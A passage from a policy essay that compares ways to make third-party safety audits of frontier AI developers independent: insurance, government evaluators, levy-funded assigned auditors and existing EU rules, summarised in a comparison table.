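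The developer would still choose its insurer and pay the premium, and it could switch when the policy ended, so insurers would compete for clients too. If one insurer demanded a three-month delay for extra testing and another didn't, the developer would have a reason to prefer the second. But unlike a lenient auditor, a lenient insurer takes on more risk for its own shareholders, so it should charge more if it understands the risk.

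That works best for harms that happen often. If a company's customer-service agents make thousands of costly mistakes a year, an insurer can count the claims and raise the premium, as insurers do in workers' compensation. AICPA, the accountants' professional body, has joined with AIUC, a company that combines standards for AI agents with insurance, to offer an audit that includes technical tests. Desai reports that AIUC's part of the audit involves retesting every quarter.

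### Whether an insurer can price a disaster

Insurers have much less data on catastrophes. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.1%, a policy that pays $10 billion after one should cost about $10 million a year before the insurer's expenses and profit. If the chance is 5%, it should cost $500 million. By the rule of three, several years without a disaster at any of the six developers would be consistent with either probability.

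An insurer has to predict legal claims as well as how the model will behave, which makes the calculation harder still. Anthropic warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share sale, according to Duball.

When insurers compete, the one with the most optimistic estimate of the risk tends to win the business. Suppose the true chance of a $10 billion disaster is 1% a year, so the fair annual premium is $100 million. Five insurers estimate the chance at 0.3%, 0.6%, 1%, 1.3% and 1.8%. Their average is correct, but the developer buys from the insurer with the lowest estimate, which quotes $30 million. That insurer has a 90% chance of going ten years without a disaster, and during that time its managers will seem to have judged the risk well.

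An insurer may profit from an underpriced policy because it can't lose more money than it has. If it has $2 billion, a 1% annual chance of losing it all costs its owners an average of $20 million a year, which is less than a $30 million annual premium. The victims would bear any losses beyond the $2 billion. Regulators can require larger reserves, and insurers can share the risk with other companies, but an extreme AI disaster could exceed what all of them could pay.

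Under the Price-Anderson Act, each US nuclear site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator has to contribute, up to an industry-wide total of roughly $16 billion. This gives operators a reason to worry about one another's safety, and a similar pool might give AI developers a reason to object when a rival skips its tests. But nuclear plants also have a public regulator with inspectors on site, and the law limits the industry's liability because the worst case would be too large to insure.

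Compulsory insurance is a good way to charge developers for ordinary harm. It would also add a second inspector whose interests differ from the developer's. I wouldn't rely on it to decide whether a model with a small chance of killing thousands of people is safe enough to release.

### Government evaluators

A government evaluator doesn't depend on a developer for fees or repeat business, because public officials choose the evaluator, taxpayers pay for it, and the developer can't dismiss it. Supporters can also point out that some tests involve secret information about weapons, which a government may be unwilling to share with a private firm.

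The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government can build a skilled team. The future of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is less secure. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. Until Congress passes a similar bill, an administration that loses interest could shrink or close the centre fairly easily.

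Finding enough qualified auditors would be a problem under any of these designs. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise to match each role on the development team. If auditing each of the six companies took 20 specialists, the work would require 120 of the few hundred people at specialised non-profits and government institutes, many of whom do research rather than audits.

Developers can usually pay evaluators much more than a civil service can. Special pay scales would help, as would short postings for researchers who want to see several companies' models. But these postings only work if evaluators are not hoping for a job at the developer they are testing, so there may need to be a cooling-off period before they can work there.

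Auditors hired by the government face political pressure instead of commercial pressure. The cuts to federal workplace inspectors and the turnover at the US audit watchdog show how quickly a new administration can change an agency. Trump told reporters in September that AI companies should police themselves, and an evaluator who answers to his administration may hesitate to advise it to delay an American company's model. The government may also want the same model for its military or intelligence agencies.

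If a government evaluator wrongly approves a model, its officials may face an embarrassing hearing, but they are unlikely to lose money. Their main incentive is professional pride, which may be quite strong in a young institute whose staff joined because they worry about AI, but a law can't guarantee that it will last. As with a regulator of auditors, fixed terms for the agency's leaders would help, and a duty to publish its findings would make interference easier to notice.

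### Assigned auditors paid from a levy

Government could also leave the testing to private auditors and take over the hiring. Developers would pay a levy into a fund, and a public body would assign each developer an auditor and pay the auditor from that fund. The body could extend an auditor's term or dismiss the auditor, and it could reduce the pay of any auditor whose work failed a recheck. This arrangement is the closest to the Gujarat experiment, where a similar change made pollution auditors report much more truthfully.

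Some developers are open to part of this idea. According to Fathom, Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that evaluators be licensed and paid from pooled funds, with safeguards against developers shopping for lenient ones. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would hire their own auditors. Anthropic would also let government block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, while OpenAI would give government only an advisory role.

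The cost would be small. If each developer's audit cost $5 million a year and the fund added 20% for rechecks, six developers would pay $6 million each, or $36 million in total. A company that only just met the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for very large developers would spend about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so its share would be less than 0.2% of its AI spending.

Assigning auditors works only if developers can't reject them at will. Suppose three auditors are qualified and one of them is lenient. Random assignment gives a developer a one in three chance of getting the lenient one. If the developer can remove one of the stricter auditors before the draw without giving a reason, its chance rises to one in two. If it can remove both, it will always get the lenient one. Developers should be able to object to a real conflict of interest or security risk, but the public body should decide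 whether the objection is valid and choose the replacement.

Assigning auditors could make them complacent, because they would no longer have to win clients, and supporters of IVOs are right that testing methods need to improve quickly. The public body could still make auditors compete on accuracy by sending another team to repeat part of each audit and giving more work to auditors whose findings held up. It could also pay a bonus for finding a serious, confirmed fault that other teams had missed.

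Assigned auditors would also need a legal right of access, since a developer that didn't choose its auditor has less reason to cooperate. The public body should recheck specific results, such as how often a safeguard failed, rather than the auditor's overall opinion.

The levy could also come under political pressure. Developers would all want to keep it low, and the public body might learn to avoid auditors who annoyed them. Setting the rate in law would help with the first problem. The body could limit the second by publishing how it makes each assignment and explaining publicly why it has dropped an auditor.

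### What the European Union already requires

Two sets of European rules show how much law can improve an audit when the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, its safety chapter commits them to appoint qualified, independent external evaluators alongside their own testers. A developer can go without external evaluators if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment, or if it searches early and finds no one qualified. The code suggests, for example, a public call lasting 20 working days.

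The second exception is realistic while experts are scarce, but a developer could abuse it by offering unattractive terms and reporting that nobody suitable had applied. A government-run list of available evaluators would make that harder. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Unlike the White House accord, the code links the outside evaluation to the risk assessment a developer makes before releasing a model, so an evaluator can't finish two years later.

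The Digital Services Act goes further, although it covers online platforms and search engines rather than AI models as such. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The company must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. The auditor can't accept a fee that depends on the result, can't have sold the company related services in the previous year, and can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

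The auditor must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the company has a month to explain in writing how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. It must publish the audit and its reply within three months of receiving the audit. It can redact confidential details from the public version, but the European Commission gets the full version. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules.

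Nearly all of this could be copied for AI developers, and it would fill most of the gaps in the accord. It wouldn't change who hires the auditor, so the auditor would still have a reason to keep the client happy. But a regulator who read the full report every year would be much better placed to notice if this influenced the audit.

The same law charges large platforms a yearly levy of up to 0.05% of their worldwide profit towards the cost of the Commission's supervision. In 2025 Meta and TikTok won a challenge to the levy because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act, but the EU court left the fees in place while the Commission corrected this. An American levy would probably face lawsuits too, so Congress should write the formula into the law. It should base the levy on revenue or computing power, because many AI developers make little or no profit.

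### How the designs compare

For catastrophic risks, the best choice is a public body that assigns licensed private auditors and pays them from a levy. The FRONTIER Act contains most of the licensing system this would need. Congress could amend it so that the Under Secretary assigned the IVO and collected its fee, while developers still hired their own auditors for the simpler yearly check of whether they follow their policies. Compulsory insurance could also cover ordinary harm, and government evaluators could do the rechecks and the tests that involve secret information.

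The scores below are judgements about how well each arrangement protects an honest result. The two European rows describe rules that already exist.

| Arrangement | Selection | Payment | Access | Consequences | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Weak: developer chooses | Weak: developer pays | Weak: developer sets the terms | Weak: no penalties | Weak: no one checks the auditor |
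| Licensed IVOs hired by developers | Fair: developer chooses from an approved list | Weak: developer pays | Fair: depends on the licensing rules | Strong if government can stop a dangerous model | Strong if government rechecks the work |
| Compulsory insurance | Fair: developer chooses the insurer, which picks the inspector | Fair: developer pays, but the insurer pays for mistakes | Strong: no access, no cover | Strong for ordinary harm, weak for catastrophes | Fair: regulators check reserves more than inspections |
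| Government evaluators | Strong: government chooses | Strong: taxpayers pay | Weak now, strong with a legal right | Fair: depends on political will | Fair: open to political pressure |
| Assigned auditors paid from a levy | Strong: developer has no choice | Strong: fee comes from a common fund | Strong with a legal right | Fair: a regulator still has to act | Strong if other teams recheck the results |
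| EU code of practice | Weak: developer chooses | Weak: developer usually pays | Fair: developer commits to adequate access | Fair: the EU can fine breaches of the AI Act | Fair: regulators can question the choice of evaluator |
| EU Digital Services Act | Fair: company chooses, under conflict rules | Weak: company pays | Strong: legal duty to cooperate | Strong: public reply and large fines | Fair: the Commission sees the full report |
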